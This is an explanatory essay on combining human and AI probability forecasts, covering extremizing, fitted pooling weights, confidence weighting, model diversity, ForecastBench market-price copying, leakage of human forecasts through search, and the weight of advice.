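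Extremizing can make the pooled forecast worse when the forecasters' shared evidence points one way and their private evidence points the other. In an earlier example, the human's forecast was 25% and the machine's was 80%, and both had seen a clue that doubled the odds. The right answer was 40%. The plain log-odds average is 54%, and extremizing with a set to 2 raises it to 57%. Doubling the average log-odds gives the private evidence its full weight but counts the shared clue twice.

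A second danger is ignoring the base rate. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two forecasters with separate evidence each say 30%. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by almost four, so the right combined forecast is 62%. Pushing 30% towards 0%, the nearer extreme, with *a* = 2 gives 16%, a move in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar (2015) therefore push the average away from the marginal mean, which for yes-or-no events is the base rate. Many forecasting questions ask whether something unusual will happen by a deadline, so this correction matters in practice.

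We usually don't know how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) look for pooling rules that work regardless of the overlap. They consider estimates of a quantity, such as economic growth, and measure a rule by how much of the possible improvement over the historical average it guarantees. With two experts, picking one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 70.6%, and averaging and then moving the result away from the historical average by a fixed factor guarantees 76%. The guarantees assume that a second piece of evidence is worth less to someone who already has the first. This assumption rules out cases like the 30 questions in the previous section, where events happened exactly when the forecasters disagreed.

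In one of their examples, two experts have normally distributed signals. The best factor is 1 if the signals are identical and 2 if they are independent. A factor of 4/3 achieves eight ninths of the possible improvement in both cases, and no other fixed factor achieves a larger share in both.

For large groups, the factor that gives their guarantee approaches √3, about 1.73. The system in *AIA Forecaster*, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses this factor. On 498 ForecastBench questions, extremizing the log-odds average of ten runs by √3 improved the Brier score to 0.1085, from 0.1140 for the simple average. The runs come from the same model and can search the same sources, so separate evidence probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. The developers found that language models hedge, for example by giving 60% to an event that deserves 85%, and multiplying the log-odds also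 corrects this. But it makes a forecast worse when the forecast is on the wrong side of 50%.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, objects that the multiplier is one more number to tune. That objection is fair when someone picks the multiplier after seeing the results. For one human and one machine with no track record, using a large multiplier such as 2 means assuming they share almost no information, which is hard to defend when both read the news.

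### Weights from past errors

Extremizing changes how far the average moves from the base rate, but it doesn't determine how much weight each forecast should get. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes one-size-fits-all methods, such as the simple average, from customized methods, which need data on past performance. Bates and Granger's 1969 method is the basic customized method.

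Suppose the human's and the AI's forecasts are right on average, with error spreads (standard deviations) of σ_H and σ_A and an error correlation of ρ. If the human gets a weight of w and the AI gets 1 − w, the variance of the pool's error is

w²σ_H² + (1 − w)²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Hσ_A

This is a parabola in w, and its lowest point is at

w = (σ_A² − ρσ_Hσ_A) / (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A)

It equals the best step in the calculation of combination value, starting from the AI's forecast. Suppose the AI's error spread is 1 and the human's is 1.5.

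| Error correlation | Best weight on the human | Error variance with the best weight | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

The AI alone has an error variance of 1, and the human's forecasts are much less accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, adding the human's forecasts with a weight of 0.23 still reduces the error variance by 13%. With equal weights, the pool is worse than the AI alone unless the correlation is below 0.25. So a team that finds no gain from a simple average hasn't shown that the human has nothing to add.

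The human's weight is zero when the correlation equals σ_A/σ_H, here 2/3, and negative when the correlation is higher. The human's errors then follow the AI's so closely, and are so much larger, that the human's forecast is most useful for showing which way the AI is wrong.

The formula also works for probabilities of yes-or-no events. Luck in the outcomes pushes the error correlation towards 1, as the previous section showed, but it also makes the two spreads similar. This moves the correlation at which the human's weight reaches zero closer to 1, so the human can still have a useful weight at a correlation of 0.95.

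Simple averages are hard to beat because the best weight has to be estimated from a limited record. On average, estimating one weight from n past forecasts raises the variance of the pool's later errors by a fraction of roughly 1/n. In the table's second row, equal weights give an error variance 0.17 higher than the best weight, so a fitted weight should do better after fewer than ten past forecasts. If the human's spread is 1.1 instead of 1.5, the best weight is 0.43 and the difference is only 0.007, so a fitted weight is likely to need about 100 past forecasts to do better than a simple average.

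### Weaker models that improve a stronger forecast

Tiwari and colleagues ran the largest test of fitted weights for language models, using 4,974 resolved questions from nine sources. Each question had an existing forecast, which came from a prediction market for 2,941 questions and from a forecasting crowd for 1,513. For the other 520, on topics like economic data, armed conflict and Wikipedia traffic, it was an average of several statistical models. Four open-weight language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, forecast each question from its text alone, without searching or seeing the existing forecast.

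The recalibrated existing forecast scored 0.0757, the best single model 0.0946 and the best pool of language models alone 0.0873. Pooling the existing forecast with the models gave 0.0732, the 3.35% improvement mentioned earlier (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

The method, which Tiwari and colleagues call a competence gate, works through the questions in order of date and uses only outcomes that were known at the time. At each question it takes the following steps:

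1. It fits one set of weights to all resolved questions, and another set to resolved questions from the same source.
2. It blends the two sets. If n questions from that source have resolved, the source's own weights count for n/(n + 50). A source with 10 resolved questions therefore relies on the general weights for 83% of the blend, while one with 1,000 relies on them for 5%.
3. It computes the weighted sum of the forecasts, cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, and recalibrates the result against the pool's own earlier forecasts.

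The blending in the second step, called shrinkage, stops a few lucky or unlucky questions from determining a source's weights. Using separate weights for each source, rather than one set for all, accounted for 0.0011 of the 0.0025 gain. About a fifth of the fitted weights were negative, and a version that allowed no negative weights scored somewhat worse, at 0.0739. Four more flexible methods, including one based on decision trees, scored between 0.0730 and 0.0732, too close to the gate's score to tell them apart.

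The gains differed a good deal by source.

| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Existing forecast, recalibrated | Pool | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (prediction market) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold (prediction market) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| ForecastBench crowd questions | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
| INFER (forecasting crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
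| US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |

The intervals for Polymarket and the four small sources left out of the table all include zero. Tiwari and colleagues also sorted the market and crowd questions into four groups by number of participants or trading volume. The models' combined weight fell from 0.20 in the quietest quarter of questions to 0.03 in the busiest. In a separate check on later questions, the gain from adding a single pooled model forecast also fell, from 0.0020 to 0.0001. This is probably because forecasts in busy markets already reflect most of the information a language model has. But busy questions may differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as how much people have written about them, and the study can't separate these explanations.

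The later test mentioned in the previous section, on 1,173 questions dated from late February 2026, found a similar gain, but the interval includes zero, so the result agrees with the earlier one but doesn't confirm it. The questions concerned 947 separate events, and Tiwari and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 events would be needed to confirm a gain of that size.

All the models' forecasts were retrospective. Each model's training data ended at least 31 days before the date of any question it received, so leaked answers are unlikely but possible. The models were also small by the standards of late 2026. The study doesn't show whether stronger systems with search would get larger weights or would mostly find information the market already had.

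### Pooling a stronger system with market prices

*AIA Forecaster* describes a forecasting system that can search. Its developers fitted a weighted average of the system's forecasts and market prices on two sets of questions, allowing no negative weights. They scored each question using weights fitted on the other questions.

| Question set | System alone | Market alone | Weight on the system | Pool |
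|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.079 |
| 1,610 questions from busier markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.106 |

On the second set, the pool beat both the system and the market. The system was clearly worse than the market but still warranted a third of the weight, far more than the 0.03 that the weaker models received in the busiest markets. The set consists of 322 markets with five forecast dates each, so it has fewer independent cases than it seems to.

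The first set has too little data to support the developers' conclusion that the market price added nothing to the system's forecast. The 95% interval for the market's weight runs from 0 to 0.58, so the data are also consistent with a simple average, which would give the market a weight of 0.5. The system's forecasts may also have used the price before they were pooled with it. On this set, the system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, and its forecasts in the pool scored 0.075. If those forecasts were made with the price, pooling them with it again could not show whether the price added information that the system lacked. Later processing steps could also explain the better score, so it is unclear whether the forecasts in the pool used the price.

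### Weighting by confidence

Fixed weights give a forecaster the same influence on every question, although people often know when they are guessing. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) let the weights vary with confidence in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Their main test used 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair was real, and the other had altered results. Human experts and three versions of the language model Llama 2 had to pick the real one, and all three models did better than the experts.

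Each member's choice enters the formula as a number, positive for abstract A and negative for abstract B, whose size is the member's confidence. People reported their confidence on a slider. A model's confidence was the difference in how predictable the two abstracts were to it. A logistic regression learns a multiplier for each member from past answers and adds the weighted numbers to get the log-odds that A is correct. If the machine is unsure and contributes +0.8, while the human is confident of the opposite answer and contributes −1.5, the total is −0.7. That gives A a 33% probability, so the team's answer is B, the human's choice.

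Adding a human improved all seven teams that the three models can form. When the researchers set all confidence levels to the same value, the human no longer helped reliably. In a second test, on recognizing objects in noisy images, humans helped just as much without the confidence ratings. The ratings therefore matter only if they add information beyond a member's average accuracy.

Language models' stated confidence may not pass that test. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether it predicted when a model would beat the existing forecast. The four models' confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A prediction based on each model's past results scored 0.68. The two findings are compatible because beating a market is harder than being right, but together they support using a person's confidence and a model's past results.

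Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only moderately better than the experts, and they warn that a human may add little to a far better machine. The method is still useful, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the finding that a human always helped needs a new test before it is applied to current models.

### Choosing members that differ

A pool's members matter as much as its weights. For a simple average of forecasts, an exact identity links its error to theirs:

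squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the average

On question A, the analyst's squared error is 0.01 and the machine's is 0.09, an average of 0.05. Each forecast is 0.1 from their mean of 0.8. Subtracting the square of that distance, 0.01, from the average error gives 0.04, the squared error of the pooled forecast. A new member can therefore help by being accurate or by differing from the others, but random differences don't help because they also raise the members' average error.

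In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to choosing which models a developer should use when limited to five forecasts per question. The candidates were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller open model that the researchers had trained on forecasting questions. They tested all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among these models, with at most three from any one, on 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

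The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best combination without it. On their scale, always answering 50% scores 0 points and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing Grok lowered the best score by 1.7 points, although Grok was only third in accuracy on its own. Removing the trained model lowered it by 0.6, and removing either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1. Gemini and GPT-5 made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

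Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they treat the ranking of the models as reliable but the sizes of the differences as approximate. Even the ranking needs checking on new questions, because they used the same 113 questions to pick the best of 101 teams and to score that team.

All of these members were machines, but the argument also applies to people. Yáñez and colleagues found that the language models agreed with each other far more than with the experts about which abstracts were hard. A developer with several similar models may therefore gain more from adding one ordinary human forecast than from adding another good model, provided the person makes the forecast without seeing the models' forecasts.

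### When the weights go out of date

A team needs many resolved questions to fit the weights for human and machine forecasts. Developers replace language models every few months, so a model could easily be replaced by the time the team has learned how much weight to give it.

The amount of data limits how well a team can estimate pooling weights. In the earlier example, where pooling cut a Brier score from 0.100 to 0.0984, the error from estimating one weight would cancel the gain until about 60 questions had resolved. With four models and four weights, it would take about 250 questions. Old questions are an unreliable test of a new model because its training data may contain the answers. Every new model therefore starts with a short usable record, however many questions the team has collected.

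Old weights can also make the pooled forecast worse than the AI's alone. In the earlier example, the AI had an error spread of 1 and the human had 1.5. If a new version reduces the AI's spread to 0.7 while the error correlation stays at 0.3, the best weight on the human falls from 0.23 to 0.08. A team that keeps 0.23 gets an error variance of 0.52, which is worse than the 0.49 it would get from the new AI alone.

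Giving the human a smaller weight than the estimate is a defence that sacrifices little accuracy. Because the error variance is a quadratic function of the weight, half the best weight still provides three quarters of the gain, and any positive weight below twice the best one is better than leaving the human out. If the team had given the human half of 0.23 from the start, its error variance would have been 0.90 with the old AI, compared with the best possible 0.87. With the new AI it would have been 0.48, almost exactly the best possible.

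Recalibration can go out of date too. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* points out that a correction fitted once only fixes the pool's average error over the whole sample. If a pool was overconfident one year and too cautious the next, the two errors can cancel and the fitted correction may do nothing. The paper's method keeps updating the correction. Corrections fitted to other questions carry a similar risk. In *AIA Forecaster*, a correction fitted to an older question set scored 0.1104 on ForecastBench, worse than the 0.1076 from the fixed multiplier of √3, which involved no fitting.

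When a model changes, the team can check whether its old pooling weights still apply by running the old and new versions on the same open questions for a few weeks and comparing their forecasts, without waiting for outcomes. If the forecasts are nearly identical, the team can keep the old weights. If they differ widely, the old record is weak evidence about the new model, and it is safer to start with the weights given to similar models and adjust them gradually as new outcomes arrive, as the competence gate does for a source with a short history.

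## Giving the human forecast to the machine

In the human-as-feature design, the machine receives the human forecast and gives the final number. The machine can be a statistical model that learns how much weight to give the human forecast by training on past cases, each with a human forecast and an outcome. It can also be a language model that receives the human forecast in its prompt but has not been trained on how to weigh it.

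### What a trained model can keep

Suppose the machine has data X on each case and the person gives a forecast H. With enough past cases, the forecasts of a flexible model that minimizes squared error approach the true probability of the event given X and H. No forecast based on the same inputs has a lower expected Brier score than that probability. In principle, then, the model uses all the information H contains about the outcome, and learns to ignore H if it contains none.

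The model can also learn when to give the human forecast more weight. Suppose half of all weeks have promotions, and a planner knows a lot about promotions but only adds noise in ordinary weeks. The best weight on the planner's forecast, with the rest on the machine's, is 0.8 in promotion weeks and 0 in ordinary weeks. If the two forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points in both kinds of week, the best single weight is 0.4, which improves the Brier score by 0.0064. A model with data on which weeks have promotions can use both weights and improve the score by 0.0128, twice as much. The competence gate does this in a limited way by fitting separate weights for each source of questions, but a trained model can vary the weight with anything in its data.

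All this applies only to the number the person typed in. A forecast of 60% may come from ignorance or from two strong clues that point in opposite directions, and the number is the same in both cases. The confidence ratings that Yáñez and colleagues collected are one extra input that could help distinguish them.

### Asking for a correction instead of a forecast

A person's forecast mixes private knowledge with facts the machine already has. A planner's sales forecast, for example, reflects both last year's sales, which the machine handles better, and a competitor's closure, which isn't in the machine's data. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking people for a private information adjustment instead of a direct forecast. This is how much the machine should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the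 machine doesn't use, such as the closure.

A simplified model shows why asking people for an adjustment instead of a direct forecast could help. Let the outcome be the sum of a public part, which the machine can calculate exactly, and a private part with variance 1, which only the person sees. The person makes random errors in handling each part. The machine can subtract the public part from a direct forecast, but not the person's error about it. An adjustment doesn't contain that error. If the remaining errors have variance n, the machine's expected squared error after training is n/(1 + n), compared with 1 without human input.

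| Variance of the person's error on public information | Variance of the person's error on private information | Squared error using the direct forecast | Squared error using the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

These made-up numbers follow the pattern that Ibrahim and colleagues prove for their own models. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with people's random error on public information and shrinks with their random error on private information. It disappears for perfectly consistent forecasters, because the machine can then calculate exactly how they used the public information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

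The method requires people to know roughly what information the machine uses. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people saw an algorithm's demand predictions for 20 products and then made their own. Telling people which data the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%. An intervention that steered them to depart from the algorithm only because of private information cut it by 34%. People made the final prediction in these experiments, so the percentages don't apply to this method, but the results suggest that people can separate out their private knowledge when they know what information the machine uses.

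That is much harder with a language model that searches the web, since nobody can list in advance what it will find. An analyst might add 10 points for a news report that the model has already retrieved. A trained correction could discount analysts' adjustments on average, but it couldn't identify which ones to discount.

Accuracy also depends on how training uses the human forecast. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) introduces Human-Guided Learning, which trains a model by repeatedly weighting human judgement against the model's predictions. This method was more accurate than pooling, manual adjustment, statistical correction of human forecasts and an established way of using judgement as a model input.

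### Cases the algorithm can't tell apart

Before it builds such a system, a company may want to know whether its experts have anything to add. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose a test for this in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. In the ideal case it starts from, two patients have identical X-rays, so any algorithm that uses only the X-ray must make the same prediction for both. If a doctor can tell which patient is ill more often than chance over many such pairs, the doctor must have information that the X-ray doesn't contain.

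Identical cases are rare, so the test looks for groups of cases that are effectively identical to a chosen set of algorithms:

1. Choose the algorithms that could feasibly do the job, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Divide the cases into groups within which every one of those algorithms has almost no relationship with the outcome, meaning a covariance no larger than a small number α in either direction.
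3. Within each group, measure the covariance between the expert's prediction H and the outcome Y.
4. Where it isn't zero, fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from H.

They prove that in every group

squared error of the line + 4 × Cov(Y, H)² ≤ squared error of any of the algorithms + 2α

The proof compares the algorithm and the line with a forecast that always gives the group's average. An algorithm that barely covaries with the outcome can improve on that average by at most 2α. The line improves on it by Cov(Y, H)² / Var(H), which is at least 4 Cov(Y, H)² because a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. If H has no covariance with the outcome, the line is flat and the expert has no influence on the forecast for that group.

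In the main experiment, eight algorithms and three radiologists looked for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But on 148 of the X-rays all eight algorithms answered yes, so their answers couldn't distinguish the patients who had atelectasis from those who didn't. The three radiologists correctly answered no for 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this group who didn't have it.

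Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group, which is true on their measure but not on accuracy. Their measure is a correlation that gives zero to anyone who always gives the same answer. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms, which predicted it for every patient, were right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. Replacing the algorithms with a radiologist would therefore have meant either one more correct diagnosis or nine fewer.

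Using the radiologist's answer as an input does better. When the first radiologist said yes, 79% of the patients had the condition, and when the radiologist said no, 49% did. Giving those two probabilities instead of 72% for everyone improves the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.187. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the probabilities were estimated and scored on the same patients. The covariance is 0.055, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.012, and the actual gain is 0.016.

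I am still cautious about treating all of this as information the algorithms lacked. The comparison uses the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, and the scores behind those answers might have separated some of the same cases if they varied from patient to patient. The answers counted as correct also came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so any habit common to radiologists would count as accuracy.

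In a second experiment, people looked at photos of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm using 33 features of the photos was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. Among photos with similar algorithmic predictions, the human guesses still predicted success. The chosen set of models here contained every decision tree up to five levels deep, so this result is stronger than one about eight particular models.

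Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied emergency room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors must admit or send home. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient. Sorting 2,893 patients by those nine facts produced 669 groups, most of them too small to test. Sorting by the risk score alone gave larger groups, and at most score levels the doctors' decisions still predicted which patients would suffer an adverse event. The decisions also added information to the predictions of any decision tree up to three levels deep. A hospital may be more likely to observe what happens to patients it admits, which could make the doctors' decisions look better than they were.

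The simplest version of the test needs only one machine's forecasts and would work for a language model. Suppose a model gave about 70% on 40 questions and 28 of the events happened, so the model was well calibrated on them. If an analyst gave more than 70% on half of these questions, where 17 events happened, and less than 70% on the other half, where 11 happened, the analyst was separating cases to which the model gave about the same probability. Replacing the model's forecasts with the frequencies in the two halves, 85% and 55%, would improve the Brier score on these questions by 0.0225. However, with only 40 questions, the difference between the halves is barely more than two standard errors.

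Both the test and the trained model assume that future cases will resemble the training cases. If an experienced planner leaves, the model will keep weighting forecasts as if that planner were still making them. Planners who learn that the machine always halves their adjustments may start doubling them. Most questions about world events also lack a long record of comparable human forecasts to train on, which is one reason developers put the human forecast in a prompt instead.

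### The human forecast in a prompt

A language model can read "the crowd says 30%" and respond sensibly without any past data. But nothing ensures that it gives the crowd's forecast the right weight, and the weight may change with the wording of the prompt.

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. The models forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus between October 2023 and January 2024. Each model first gave a probability range, and the researchers used its midpoint as the forecast. A second prompt then gave the model the human crowd's median, told it that single forecasters rarely beat crowds but that crowds are sometimes wrong, and asked for an update. Neither model could search, and the researchers ran each question three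 times.

Seeing the human median improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28%. GPT-4's Brier score fell from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. But averaging the models' original forecasts with the human median gave a score of 0.12, significantly better than either model's own update. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They also treated the three runs of each question as separate cases, which makes the evidence from 31 questions look stronger than it is.

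The models moved further when they started further from the crowd, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the starting distance and the size of the update. They therefore came fairly close to taking a weighted average with a weight nobody had chosen. Their probability ranges also narrowed when the human median fell inside them. Schoenegger and colleagues consider this an appropriate response to new information, but it is appropriate only to the extent that the crowd had evidence the model lacked.

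A much larger experiment produced the earlier finding by Tiwari and colleagues that seeing the existing forecast makes models more accurate but roughly halves their combination value. The four models forecast all 4,974 questions without search, once from the question alone and once with the existing forecast in the prompt.

| Measure | Blind | Shown the existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
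| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average disagreement, in percentage points | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| Models' combined weight in a pool | 0.133 | 0.063 |
| Combination value | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |

The models made poor use of the human forecast they saw. After recalibration, that forecast scored 0.0757 by itself, so models that had copied it would probably have done far better than 0.0979. Using the model's answer as the final forecast would have lost much of the information in the market or crowd forecast, even though that forecast was in the prompt.

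Copying by a fixed proportion can't cause the fall in combination value. Suppose a model moved 43% of the way to the existing forecast on every question, which would account for the fall in average disagreement. Every disagreement would shrink to 57% of its former size, so the numerator and denominator of E[de]² / E[d²] would shrink by the same factor and combination value would stay the same. The best step would lengthen from 0.13 to 0.23 to undo the copying.

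Instead, combination value fell by 53%, and the weight fell too. The models' revisions must have been uneven, and either removed useful disagreements more readily than useless ones or added new errors. No fixed formula applied afterwards to the shown forecasts and the existing ones can recover the lost information.

Tiwari and colleagues give no confidence interval for the drop and say only that it is consistent with more imitation. They also don't explain how they summarized the four models in one figure. A single step of 0.063 with disagreements of that size could improve the score by at most 0.0003, so the reported 0.00072 must come from combining the models or question sources some other way. The experiment is still good evidence for collecting the machine's forecast blind. It is weaker evidence about models that search, or about more capable models, which may handle a number in the prompt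 better.

### Market prices in ForecastBench

Half the questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The benchmark records the market price or crowd forecast when it builds the question set, ten days before forecasts are due, and gives this "freeze value" to forecasters. A model can therefore score well on these questions by using its own evidence, the freeze value, or both.

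In July 2026, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complained that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently. It cited an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the correlation is strikingly high even for this kind of data. Half of the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0 or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market on those. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 points, a forecaster who typically differs from the market by 10 points still has a correlation of 0.96. At 0.994, the typical difference is only 4 points.

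*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post with linked code, analysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries with at least 50 such questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest.

ForecastBench scores market questions against the price on the day forecasts are due, and Dominus used the same price. The forecasters had received a price ten days older, so the post's opening isn't quite accurate when it describes 442 entries as worse than "the price they were handed". On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A forecaster who copied the supplied price would therefore be expected to score 0.0076 worse than the newer price, and on enough questions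 would count as significantly worse. An entry could also reliably beat the price it received and still fail this test.

The 527 also seem to include entries that never received a price, since ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without it, and outside developers don't publish their prompts. So we can't tell from the figures of 442 and zero how many entries beat the price they were given. In a rougher comparison in the same post, which uses the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than someone who copied that price. The comparison includes no significance test and assumes that every entry faced a typical mix of questions.

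The most informative evidence comes from comparing ForecastBench's own models with and without the price on the same questions. Dominus reports the results on the benchmark's index, which runs from 50 for always answering 50% to 100 for perfect forecasts. The last column converts them back to Brier scores.

| Forecast | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
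| ForecastBench's models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The supplied price, copied exactly | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| The price on the due date, copied exactly | 72.3 | 0.077 |

Providing the market price improved 29 of 30 runs, but the typical run still did worse than the price itself. Adding news doesn't seem to have helped much. In the first round of ForecastBench (2025), a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on 76 market questions with the price, and 0.112 with the price and news articles. That difference is too small to mean anything on so few questions.

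As with the weaker models in the pooling experiments, a model that does worse than the price may still add information to it. Testing this for a ForecastBench entry would require pooling the entry with the supplied price and scoring the result on new questions. If the entry saw the price, the test would measure only the information its forecast still added after seeing it.

### Human forecasts that arrive through search

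A developer can leave the human forecast out of the prompt and still give it to the machine by accident. A model that searches for news about an election may retrieve betting odds, a columnist's prediction, or the Metaculus page the question came from. Anyone who reads only the prompt would then wrongly think the model had not seen a human forecast.

Dominus raises this possibility for ForecastBench, where an outside system could fetch a current price just before submitting. Its forecasts would then be closer to the due-date price than to the one supplied. But a system with good independent evidence might also end up close to the market, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the system fetched the price. The same post mentions a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions while relying on market trackers, but matching a forecast it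 had read is no evidence that the system had any other information.

The first study in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* compared twelve models, three of which had internet access, with the human crowd. On 15 of the 31 questions, Schoenegger and colleagues collected the machine forecasts before Metaculus revealed the crowd's forecast. On the rest, a model with search could in principle have found the crowd's forecast. There is no sign that search helped, since GPT-4 scored 0.16 with it and 0.15 without.

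The harm from a leak depends on how the forecasts are combined. Suppose an analyst has private evidence that raises an event's chance from 50% to 80%, and publishes the 80% forecast. A model with no evidence of its own finds it and also answers 80%. A simple average is still 80%, which is correct. But a pool that treats the two forecasts as independent evidence multiplies their odds, 4 × 4, and gets 94%. Fitted weights can also be wrong if the leak is intermittent, because the team will have fitted them to a mix of blind and exposed forecasts.

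Blocking prediction markets and forecasting sites removes the most obvious way for the model to find human forecasts, but news articles also quote odds. A more thorough check is to save every page the model retrieves and search the text for probabilities, odds and named forecasters. Running the model on the same questions with and without search also helps, but if search brings its forecast closer to the human one, the model could have found the human forecast or just read the same news. The saved pages can help distinguish these cases, because if they contain a human forecast of the event, the model didn't forecast blind, even if the prompt omitted that forecast.

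## Giving the machine's forecast to the human

In the AI-as-adviser design, the person sees the machine's forecast and then gives the final number. An analyst who asks a chatbot for a probability before filing an estimate is using this design, even if nobody planned it. The analyst can still use information the machine doesn't have, but how much that information affects the final forecast depends on how far the analyst moves towards the machine's number.

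### Weight of advice

The standard measure of this movement is the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the first forecast to the advice that a person moves when revising:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. In the earlier example, the human's forecast was 25% and the machine's was 80%. If the human sees the 80% and moves 40% of the way toward it (a weight of 0.4), the final forecast is 25 + 0.4 × 55 = 47%.

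If a platform averages this 47% with the machine's 80%, it gets 63.5%. The machine then has 70% of the weight and the human's original 25% has only 30%, even though the formula weights the two forecasts equally. The machine gets 50% from the formula and another 20% through its influence on the human's revised forecast. Averaging the two original forecasts would have given 52.5%. The platform can still get that figure by giving the revised forecast five sixths of the weight, but only if it knows how far the human moved.

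Knowing the weight of advice, w, also makes it possible to recover the first forecast:

first forecast = (final forecast − w × advice) / (1 − w)

Here that is (47 − 0.4 × 80) / 0.6 = 25%. If we wrongly assume a weight of 0.3, we get 33%, and if we assume 0.5, we get 14%. Rounding causes larger errors as the weight rises. With a weight of 0.9, the same person would arrive at 74.5%, and if they report 75%, the recovered forecast is 30% instead of 25%. At a weight of 1, the final forecast is 80% whatever the person thought at first, so we can't recover their original forecast.

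If people always moved by the same fraction, their revised forecasts would have as much to add to the machine's as their first forecasts did, for the same reason that copying by a fixed proportion doesn't reduce a language model's combination value. But if the weight varies from question to question for reasons unrelated to the evidence, the share of the combination value that survives is

(average of 1 − w)² / average of (1 − w)²

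For example, a person who gives the machine's forecast a weight of 0.2 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half keeps 90% of their independent information. Someone who adopts the machine's forecast on 40% of questions and ignores it on the rest has the same average weight, 0.4, but keeps only 60%. People can also vary the weight for good reasons. If they hold on to their first forecast when they have information the machine lacks, their revised forecasts may be more useful than their first ones.

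### Anchoring and justified updating

Anchoring means giving a number more weight in an estimate than it deserves as evidence. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's numbers differed by 55 and the estimates differed by 20, so people gave an irrelevant number a weight of 20/55, or 0.36.

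A machine's forecast is different because it usually contains some evidence, so the right weight is rarely zero. It depends on how much of the machine's evidence the person already has. For the human at 25% and the machine at 80%, the correct joint forecasts worked out earlier imply these weights:

| Evidence that both forecasts include | Correct final forecast | Justified weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
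| None | 57% | 0.58 |
| A clue that doubles the odds | 40% | 0.27 |
| Everything the machine had | 25% | 0 |
| Everything the human had | 80% | 1 |

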